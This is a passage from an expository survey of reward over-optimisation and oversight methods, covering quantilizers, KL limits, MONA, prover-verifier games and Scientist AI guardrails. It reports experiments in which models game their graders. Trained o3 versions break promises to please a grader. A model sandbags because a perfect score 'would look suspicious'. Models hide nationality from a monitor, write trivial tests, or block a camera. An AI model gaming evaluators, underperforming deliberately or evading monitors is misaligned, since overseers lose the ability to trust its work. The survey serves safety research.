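The evidence that larger generators over-optimise earlier comes from the runs with reasoning evaluators. Generators of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter generator peaked near step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one near step 130. In a separate comparison, the 4-billion-parameter generator's rating from its own evaluator rose by 163 points between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference fell by 301.

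Mahmoud and colleagues found nothing similar. For generators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate on medical questions started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The results may conflict partly because Raychev and colleagues plotted quality against training steps, while Gao and colleagues plotted it against KL divergence. A larger generator could peak at an earlier step because it moves further with each step. But the larger generator in the 2022 experiments moved less per step, so this explanation works only if the newer training method behaves differently. The conflict could also be due to chance, because each curve in the newer work comes from a single training run.

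Replacing the reasoning evaluator with a verdict-only one of the same size removed the early decline, and the 8-billion-parameter generator then peaked at step 450. Parameter counts alone therefore do not show whether a generator is too strong for its evaluator.

The larger generators also reached higher peak true quality in all three groups' work, so a developer who can tell when to stop training would lose quality by choosing a smaller one. If the developer can't tell, a smaller generator might be safer because its quality may take longer to decline.

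Mahmoud and colleagues offer one way to tell when a rising evaluator score no longer reflects better answers. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to produce the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the generator learns what the rubric requires. With the weaker evaluator, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the score the evaluator gave kept rising almost to the end of training. The method worked for all three generator sizes and needed no stronger evaluator during training.

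### Learning to please the grader

A generator that understands how its grader works could figure out what the grader rewards and aim for that directly. Christiano assumes an agent that behaves this way in his argument for a better-informed overseer.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning produces generators that seek their grader's approval. This is hard to observe because, when the grader rewards good work, such a generator behaves like one that is trying to do its job. So the experiment had to make the model believe that its grader rewarded behavior that conflicted with what its developers wanted.

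The team took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents with these preferences reversed. They used documents because the model might have treated the scenario as a test if this information had been in the prompt. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

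A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More reinforcement learning therefore widened the difference from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader. The trend was stronger on some tasks than others. All of these results come from models without the safety training that released models get.

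A generator that aims to please its grader can also try to hide what it has done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A cap on parameters would not necessarily prevent this, because in the o3 experiment the tendency grew as the same model was trained further. This is a good reason not to rely on the 2022 laws for current generators.

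### Strong students of weak supervisors

A strong generator can sometimes learn well from a weaker evaluator. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels. Although the labels contained many mistakes, GPT-4 became more accurate than the model that produced them.

Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student would reach 90% if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 84% with the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80%. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% on language tasks when the training method let it keep its own confident answers even where the labels disagreed. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people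 prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10%. This result is discouraging for weak supervision because developers use such predictors as evaluators.

The usual explanation is that the strong model can already do the task, and the labels only specify which task to do. Aouad and colleagues rule this out in their model by assuming that the generator starts with no information about which responses are good.

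*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moses Charikar and colleagues, 2024) turns this explanation into a theorem about predicting numbers. Under certain conditions, the student's average squared error is at most the supervisor's error minus the average squared difference between student and supervisor. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the difference is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student improves on the supervisor because it cannot reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes. If it is flexible enough to copy them all, the difference is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

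In *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (2024), Wenkai Yang and colleagues gave strong students a second goal that conflicted with the supervisor's. The students tended to behave well in cases within the supervisor's knowledge and badly in cases outside it, and this became more common as the capability gap grew. Most weak-to-strong experiments have the student imitate a fixed set of labels, so it cannot search for outputs that the supervisor overrates. These experiments therefore do not show what would happen under reinforcement learning.

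### Training a generator to be checkable

Developers can also train a strong generator to produce work that a weaker evaluator can check. Cem Anil and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems.

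The verifier is a small model that learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover is a larger model that earns a reward for convincing the verifier, using correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the process repeats.

Over several rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People checking solutions under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful prover's work, though no humans took part in the training. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the solutions became harder for people to check.

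Training the helpful prover to write checkable solutions gave it only about half the accuracy gain of a model trained for correctness alone. A capability cap also trades performance for easier oversight, but here the generator remains much stronger than its evaluator. Training the verifier required problems with known answers. The training also produced a prover whose wrong solutions became harder for people to detect, and a developer would need to keep that version out of use.

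### Critics that train alongside the generator

The verifier in these games keeps learning as the prover changes. The 2022 law for reinforcement learning gives a rough estimate of how much this can help. Divide a distance d into k equal stages and train a new evaluator for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

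In the earlier example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, four stages would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from 1.5 to about 3.5. The formula cannot hold for unlimited k, because it fails over very short distances.

*RLAC* (2025) tests a version in which the generator and evaluator learn together. The evaluator is a critic that identifies one way the output is likely to fail, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that breaks a program. An outside validator then checks only that point. The critic earns the reward if the failure is real, and the generator earns it otherwise. For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, this method produced slightly more accurate text than checking every fact did, and it used 77,000 checks instead of 439,000.

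In the programming experiment, a critic that did not learn became less useful as the generator trained. Over three rounds, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. The generator had learned to avoid the fixed critic's usual tests, partly by writing simpler programs. The drop doesn't seem to come from the generator making fewer errors, since it ended up solving 92.1% of the test problems with the fixed critic, against 93.3% with the learning critic.

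The biographies show a similar evasion. A 4-billion-parameter generator trained against a fixed critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts than one trained against a learning critic, 82.5% compared with 81.7%, but it achieved this by writing less. Its biographies contained about 18 correct facts on average, down from nearly 20 before training. With the learning critic, the number rose to almost 22.

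The critic and generator in the biography experiment started as copies of the same model, so the critic was initially no more capable than the generator. It kept up because it continued to learn and the validator gave it reliable feedback. Wang and colleagues warn that without such feedback, an evaluator and a generator that adapt to each other can develop the same blind spots. When random verdicts replaced the validator's, training made the biographies slightly less accurate.

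## Limiting how hard the system searches

A system can become far more capable without further training if its generator tries many times. Capping the generator's capability may therefore achieve little without also limiting search, including both how many candidates the system considers and how hard it selects among them.

### Many attempts by a weak generator

Suppose a generator solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and a perfect evaluator checks each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 500 of them all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the system finds a right answer about 99.3% of the time.

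An imperfect evaluator changes this. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the false acceptance rate, and suppose the evaluator accepts every right answer. Each attempt yields an accepted right answer with probability p and an accepted wrong one with probability f(1 − p), so the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

When p and f are both 1%, this is 0.01/0.0199, or about half, no matter how many attempts the generator makes. The table shows how often the system is right if it submits one of its accepted answers at random and fails when it has none.

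| Attempts | Perfect evaluator | 1% false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50.2% |

Iyengar proves that the loss from false acceptances is at most the number of attempts times the false acceptance rate. With a few attempts, the system therefore performs almost as well as it would with a perfect evaluator, but with many attempts its performance reaches a ceiling. Raising the ceiling to 99% in this example would require a false acceptance rate of about 1 in 10,000.

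Asking the evaluator several times and taking the majority verdict does not reliably improve accuracy, because its verdicts on the same answer are not independent. If it accepts a wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of three verdicts will accept that answer 65% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, concluded that if the evaluator is imperfect, no amount of resampling would let a weak generator match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. On two standard sets of programming problems with limited tests, the best number of attempts was often below 10, because beyond that the harm from accepting wrong solutions outweighed the benefit of more attempts.

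However, a better evaluator raises the ceiling without any change to the generator. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, had an exact evaluator. The system looked for large cap sets, which are collections of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid with three positions per dimension. A language model wrote short programs that decided the order in which to add points. An ordinary program then built each set and counted its points, and the best of the model's programs went back into its prompt as examples to improve on.

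Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a slower, better one and drew about a million samples from it. Their system, FunSearch, found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The model was not trained on the problem, and the results did not depend much on which model they used. Limiting the generator's quality would not have prevented this discovery, but allowing only a few hundred samples might have.

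A system can also get much of this benefit from evaluators that often make mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, which combines the scores of many reward models and language-model judges. One comparison used 33 evaluators with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The evaluators differed widely in accuracy, so weighting them using labelled answers gave results up to 11.2 percentage points better than a simple average.

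Labelled answers are usually scarce, so Weaver estimates most of this from how often the evaluators agree. For example, suppose half of all answers are right and two evaluators make independent mistakes. If both guess, they will both accept 25% of answers. If both are 80% accurate, they will both accept 34% (half of 0.8² plus half of 0.2²). The calculation can be reversed to estimate accuracy from the rate of agreement. This estimate can be wrong if the evaluators share blind spots, because agreement on the same wrong answers then looks like accuracy.

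With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, Weaver selected a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average across reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as o3-mini, an OpenAI model with much more training for reasoning. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model of only 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score, and it kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy. A cap of 72 billion parameters on every component would still have allowed a system that performed like a stronger model.

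### Checking each step

Search becomes much more powerful if the evaluator can check partial work. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the generator gets each step right half the time, provided the earlier steps are right. It completes a correct solution about once in a million attempts. If the evaluator checks each step and the generator retries each step until it passes, each step takes two tries on average, so the whole solution takes about 40 tries.

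*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for evaluators that learn from an expert's corrections. A generator that produces a correct next step with probability at least α may have only an α^L chance of completing L steps alone. A learned evaluator can raise this to a high probability, which is an exponential improvement. The result also holds for a group of generators, as long as at least one of them is good enough at each step.

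A false acceptance by the evaluator does more harm than a false rejection, because it lets the generator build on a mistake instead of just trying again. In the example, a 1% false acceptance rate would make each accepted step right about 99% of the time, and all 20 steps right about 82% of the time.

Eliminating false acceptances can make learning very slow. Suppose the correct evaluator is one of 1,000 candidates. A learner that follows the majority of the candidates still consistent with the expert's corrections makes at most about 10 mistakes. In the worst case, a learner that must never accept a wrong step makes 999 mistakes, all of them false rejections. Allowing one false acceptance in that case reduces the total to one mistake.

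The theorem assumes that a perfect evaluator is among the candidates and that the generator always has a reasonable chance of finding a good next step. A cap on the generator can still work when the second assumption fails. If a task needs an idea that the generator will practically never produce, neither repeated sampling nor step-by-step checking will supply it. A cap that only makes success unlikely gives much less protection.

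A limit on search therefore has to cover the number of attempts, the feedback the generator gets between them, and how often the evaluator checks partial work. A limit of 100 attempts would stop the 20-step generator if the evaluator checked only complete solutions, but not if it checked every step. The limit also works only while the developer controls how the generator runs, because anyone with a copy of the model can run more attempts and use a different evaluator.

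### Satisficing

Another way to limit search is to change how the system selects among candidates. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected score reaches a threshold, instead of looking for the highest score. This seems safer, since reaching a decent score is less likely to require an extraordinary plan.

The rule still allows extraordinary plans. Suppose a patch is acceptable if at least 95% of the tests pass. A modest fix may qualify, but so would a patch that rewrites the tests. A satisficer has no reason to prefer the modest fix, and may choose the other patch if its search finds that one sooner.

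*New paper* (2015), an article from the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives another objection. A satisficer might build a maximiser, because maximising is an extremely effective way to reach a threshold.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models while they generate text. Its method maximises one main objective and requires the others to meet thresholds. It is still unclear whether this reduces over-optimisation. The method still maximises the main objective, so it probably gives little protection against flaws in that objective's evaluator.

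### Quantilizers

The MIRI article introduced Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people have reason to trust, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q nears zero it approaches a maximiser.

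A patch-writing system could approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1 by drawing 1,000 patches from a model that imitates careful programmers, keeping the 100 with the highest scores and choosing one of them at random.

The safety guarantee follows from how much the quantilizer can change each probability. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions outside the top fraction get probability zero, and those inside become 1/q times as likely, so P(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any harm from action a that the evaluator overlooks, with c(a) ≥ 0. Multiplying by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

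Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it. It is reached when all the harmful actions are among the highest-scoring ones.

Suppose a decision drawn from the base distribution has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. With q = 0.1, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per decision. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected number of catastrophes could be as high as one, and if the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one could be as high as 63%. To keep the expected number below 0.01 over a million decisions with the same q, the base risk would have to be below 1 in a billion.

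No selection rule with the same guarantee can achieve a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, all the hidden harm might come from that action, and the guarantee would fail. Within that limit, a rule maximizes the expected score by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

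Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee, because the harm from the selected draft cannot exceed the combined harm from all n drafts. The expected harm from the best of 10 is therefore at most 10 times that of a single draft. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same bound but selects higher-ranked drafts, on average at the 95th percentile of the base distribution, compared with about the 91st for best-of-10. Limiting the number of drafts is still a safeguard, since the best of 500 could carry up to 500 times the expected harm of one draft.

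Quantilizers also address the objection about satisficers. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most ten times as likely as a person to respond to a bug report by building a powerful maximiser, so if a person would almost never do this, the quantilizer is also unlikely to.

### Choosing the base distribution and q

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. Human behaviour is the obvious choice, but a developer would usually have to use a model that imitates it. If the model produces a dangerous action once in 10,000 cases when people never would, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise this to once in 1,000. Human examples can also contain the problem that the quantilizer is supposed to avoid, as when programmers already write code to impress an automated reviewer.

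Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) examines which assumptions justify the method. Carey writes the true value of an action as the score it receives plus a hidden effect that the score leaves out. The best strategy depends on how good or bad the hidden effects can be:

- If they can only be harmful, with no limit on the harm, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result.
- If there is a fixed limit on the harm, choosing the highest-scoring action may be better.
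- If they can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation gives a guarantee.

The last case is awkward because ordinary actions may have enormous long-term effects, both good and bad. These might roughly cancel out in the base distribution, but a quantilizer could keep most of the bad effects and lose the good ones. Its bound on harm would then not bound the overall result. The MIRI article also warns that quantilizers behave badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

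When hidden effects can only be harmful, the choice of q is a trade-off. The guaranteed value is the average score of the top fraction q minus k/q, where k is the expected hidden harm under the base distribution. As an example, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and k is 0.5 points. The top fraction then averages 100 − 50q, so the guarantee is

100 − 50q − 0.5/q

Imitation (q = 1) guarantees 49.5 points, q = 0.1 guarantees 90, and q = 0.01 guarantees 49.5 again. The best choice here is q = 0.1. In practice nobody knows k exactly, and underestimating it leads to a q that is too small. If most actions score about the same, selection gains little, and imitation is better.

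Small decisions can also combine to cause harm. Suppose a patch writer quantilizes ten changes separately with q = 0.1. Each change is harmless alone, but all ten together create a security hole. The probability of that combination could rise by a factor of 10¹⁰. If the harms only add up, the factor remains 10. Quantilizing the whole series as one decision also keeps the factor at 10, but the system then has to generate and score complete series, and it gains less from selection at each step.

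*Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey thought that experiments were needed to show how useful it would be for realistic tasks.

Some newer work changes the scores instead of the selection rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from each draft's score based on the reward model's uncertainty about it, then selects the draft with the highest adjusted score. This could allow a larger search than a quantilizer does, but it relies on recognising which outputs the evaluator can't score reliably, which a quantilizer's guarantee doesn't require.

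### KL penalties and early stopping

When developers train a generator, they usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL

where KL is the divergence from the original generator and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, an output that scores one point more than another becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to it. A larger β keeps the generator closer to where it started. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

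Early stopping simply ends training after a limited time. Both methods are meant to stop the generator before over-optimisation begins.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) interprets both as limits on capability, because they restrict how much an agent can learn about its environment. In one of its examples, an agent maintains software for a power grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent could reduce them by loosening the safety thresholds, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

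They prove that an objective must contain a great deal of information about people's preferences before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. The amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs in case some are unattainable. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the objective has to cover about a million safe outcomes. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others or, in an extended version, nothing about outcomes outside a cluster of similar ones, so evaluators that generalise well might need less information.

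A second result, called Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. Some objective and some amount of optimisation together do better than no optimisation, however little information the objective may contain. The theorem requires only that some untrained strategies are better than others. But it proves only that a suitable objective exists, so it doesn't guarantee that a given evaluator has a safe amount of optimisation or show a developer how to find that amount.

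### When a KL limit fails

A KL limit controls the average change in an output's log-probability, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely any output can become. The difference matters for rare disasters. Suppose the original generator produces a disastrous output with probability 10⁻¹², and training raises this to 0.1%. The output is now a billion times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise the probability to at most 10⁻¹¹.

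Whether training favors such a change depends on the evaluator's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats an output's score as its true quality plus an error. It distinguishes light-tailed errors, where very large values are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential.

They prove that if the original generator's errors are heavy-tailed, a new generator can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired. The construction chooses a threshold t and raises the probability of an error above t to c/t. Each such error is larger than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average score. The cost is approximately

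KL ≈ (c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(error > t)]

This example uses c = 10 and compares two kinds of error. The probability of an error above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New probability of a larger error | KL, heavy-tailed | KL, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

When the evaluator's errors have heavy tails, the generator can behave almost exactly as before but very occasionally produce an output that the evaluator enormously overrates. Its average score rises by at least 10 points, while the average quality of its work barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They use "catastrophic" to mean only that optimisation produces no improvement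 over the original generator, although a rare overrated output could also do harm.

Replacing the KL penalty with a score threshold does not solve the problem. If errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of outputs above the threshold approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. This happens because an extremely high score is much more likely to come from one huge error than from unusually good work. The result applies to satisficers that choose at random among acceptable outputs, and to quantilizers as q approaches zero, which would keep their bound on harm but lose their benefit.

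With light-tailed errors, by contrast, loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided the errors are independent of quality and quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched directly for texts with very high scores. The scores looked light-tailed overall, though one test was ambiguous. Using the best text from the direct search 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed a larger error.

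Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation even though errors in reward models seem to be light-tailed, probably because the errors are not independent of quality. A KL limit may still help when errors depend on quality, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

Heavy tails may become more common as developers use other sources of reward, such as financial returns, which are heavy-tailed. Putting upper and lower limits on the reward would prevent this failure, but a trading agent would then be penalized no more for a huge loss than for one that just reached the lower limit. Scores from evaluators that only accept or reject already have such limits.

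### Optimising one step at a time

Search can also extend over time, because an agent may take an action now to earn a better score later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits this kind of search. It is meant for cases where several actions together exploit the evaluator, although none would do so alone. For instance, an agent that writes its own tests can write easy ones first and poor code afterwards.

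Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for its immediate score and for the scores that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses only

immediate score + approval

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing its actual consequences. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training reinforces a step only if the overseer expects it to help. If the agent writes easy tests that make later cheating possible, the reward for that cheating doesn't reinforce writing the tests. This removes the incentive to set up the cheating, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the scheme.

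Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The evaluator rewarded tests for being correct but did not check whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made passing them trivial. Its scores rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model scored lower during training but did better on the separate tests.

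In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only that summary. The applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, but the experimenters biased the data so that nationality always did. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. When finances were identical, it wrote a fairly neutral summary for a Welsh applicant and a more doubtful one for an English applicant. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. When the experimenters switched the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model made about as many right decisions as possible without using nationality.

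The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode after the first block went in, but an agent that planned far enough ahead could obstruct the camera and push in a second. The MONA agent didn't learn to do this. When the approval was very inaccurate, the agent needed to plan somewhat further ahead to complete the task, but it still succeeded without obstructing the camera over a range of planning horizons.

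The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In a variation of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and checking the result. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to their tone.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. A model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers, or persuade the overseer that a bad plan is promising. MONA also does not remove bad habits the model already had. The language-model experiments had only two steps, and the programming experiment used a prompt instructing the model to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. These experiments show that the method can work, but not how well it would work on long tasks with current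 models.

The restriction that provides the protection also reduces performance. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so MONA would have made it very hard to learn. The agent's long-term planning depends on the overseer's foresight, so a more capable overseer would allow better plans.

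Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, since better monitoring seemed sufficient. They advised designers who do use it to make each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately. Larger steps let the agent discover more by itself but also leave more room for cheating within a step.

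## Why a narrow evaluator might be easier to trust

A developer who limits search still relies on the evaluator, and so needs a reason to trust it. One common reason is that the evaluator is narrow. It can be narrow in role, meaning it only returns verdicts, or narrow in competence, meaning it is capable in only one domain.

The general-purpose language models used as evaluators in many of the experiments above are narrow only in role, since they are capable of many other tasks. A small model that finds one kind of security flaw and then rewrites the code is narrow only in competence, since it does more than evaluate. Lean's kernel is narrow in both role and competence because all it can do is check proofs.

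### What each kind of narrowness provides

An evaluator with a narrow role can add little of its own to the result. A reviewer that picks one of 1,024 draft patches contributes at most 10 bits of information, while a ten-kilobyte patch contains about 80,000, so the reviewer could hardly insert its own design into the program through that choice. But a small output doesn't limit the damage from a wrong verdict, because a single bit is enough to approve a patch that gives an attacker the customer database.

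An evaluator with a narrow role also takes no actions of its own. It can't install software or send messages, and it affects the world only through whoever acts on its verdicts. That influence can still be large. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail may help cause the failure.

A narrow evaluator is easier to test. If it only has to detect one kind of flaw, its developer can collect examples and measure how many it misses. As a rule of thumb, if an evaluator rejects all of n representative bad outputs, we can say with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 3/n of such outputs. Rejecting all of 3,000 examples would therefore put the rate below 0.1%. For an evaluator that has to catch every harmful patch, nobody knows what a representative sample would contain. Even a good test score may not carry over to training. The reasoning evaluators scored well on fixed tests but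 usually produced worse generators when used for training.

Small specialised evaluators also take few resources to copy, so a developer can run one on every output. However, copies make the same mistakes, so ten of them provide little more protection than one.

Neither kind of narrowness prevents an evaluator from favouring verdicts for their later effects. Whether it does depends on its training. Suppose a developer tries several versions of a reviewer and keeps the one whose approved patches lead to the fewest complaints. This could favour a reviewer that approves patches which hide error messages from users. The reviewer still only approves or rejects patches, but the developer has selected it for the effects of those decisions.

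### Scientist AI: a narrow role with broad competence

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). It argues that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such risks. Narrow competence limits a system's intelligence. The paper instead proposes removing goals, with an evaluator called Scientist AI that would know a great deal but whose only action would be to state probabilities.

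The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect, and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. An inference machine, which keeps no memory between questions, then averages over the theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. In the ideal case, each question has exactly one correct probability, so the system can't choose an answer to suit a hidden purpose. A real neural network would only approximate this.

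To act as a guardrail for another AI system, Scientist AI would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates it, and block the action if that probability is above a threshold. The estimate would be averaged over theories, so it can include risks that a single theory misses. Suppose two theories explain a program's logs equally well, but a patch is harmless under the first and has a 4% chance of deleting customer records under the second. The average risk is 2%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the patch. An ordinary network might use only the first theory and estimate no risk.

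The guardrail must also be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", because a more capable system might find a way around it. Scientist AI is therefore a version of the proposal to keep the generator weaker than the evaluator, but it strengthens the evaluator instead of capping the generator.

Scientist AI could still become part of an agent if a user repeatedly asked it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carried out the answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers for this misuse. They also plan a simpler guardrail for the near term, made by fine-tuning an existing language model. That model would have learned by imitating people, which the full design tries to avoid.

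### Training without a stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a partly formal safety argument for the component that answers questions, called the Predictor.

The argument starts with the training data, where every record is labeled as either a factual observation, such as a measurement or the output of a program, or a communication act, meaning that somebody said something. For example, the statement "The maintainer wrote that this patch fixes the leak" can be true even if the patch does nothing. Whether the patch fixes the leak is a separate, hidden fact, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. The aim is for the Predictor to explain what people say, including their lies and mistakes, without learning to talk like them.

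Training moves the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and a fixed collection of data. Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it may not reward or select a Predictor because of the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. The Predictor may forecast those effects, and training may correct the forecasts. Developers may not choose between two saved versions by comparing what happened after release, but they can add those events to the data for a later training run.

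The formal definition considers every way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged. If σ is such a relabelling, a consequence-invariant Predictor Q satisfies

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every question about y given x. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and its chance of moving right is whatever probability the Predictor announces, within limits. Any announcement in that range is accurate, so a Predictor with a preferred destination could steer the marker there without ever making a bad forecast. Swapping left and right is an allowed relabelling, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that pushes right at position −3 must push left equally hard at position 3. It therefore can't drive the marker to position 5 from both sides. It could still drive the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.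 The protection covers only outcomes that have such a counterpart.

The Predictor also supplies the guardrail's estimates of harm. The designer specifies a harmful event H, and the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of H by at least α compared with withholding it. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

With α = 0.1, for example, the system could release an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 1.1%, an increase of 0.096 in log-odds. It would withhold one that raises the risk to 1.2%, an increase of 0.18. The scale measures relative changes, so the guardrail would also block an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million, even though it adds only a thousandth as much risk as the first answer. To prevent infinite values, the formal treatment rounds very small probabilities up to a fixed minimum, so changes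 below that minimum don't count. The comparison assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, which may be wrong for a patch that would stop an attack in progress.

### What the safety theorem bounds

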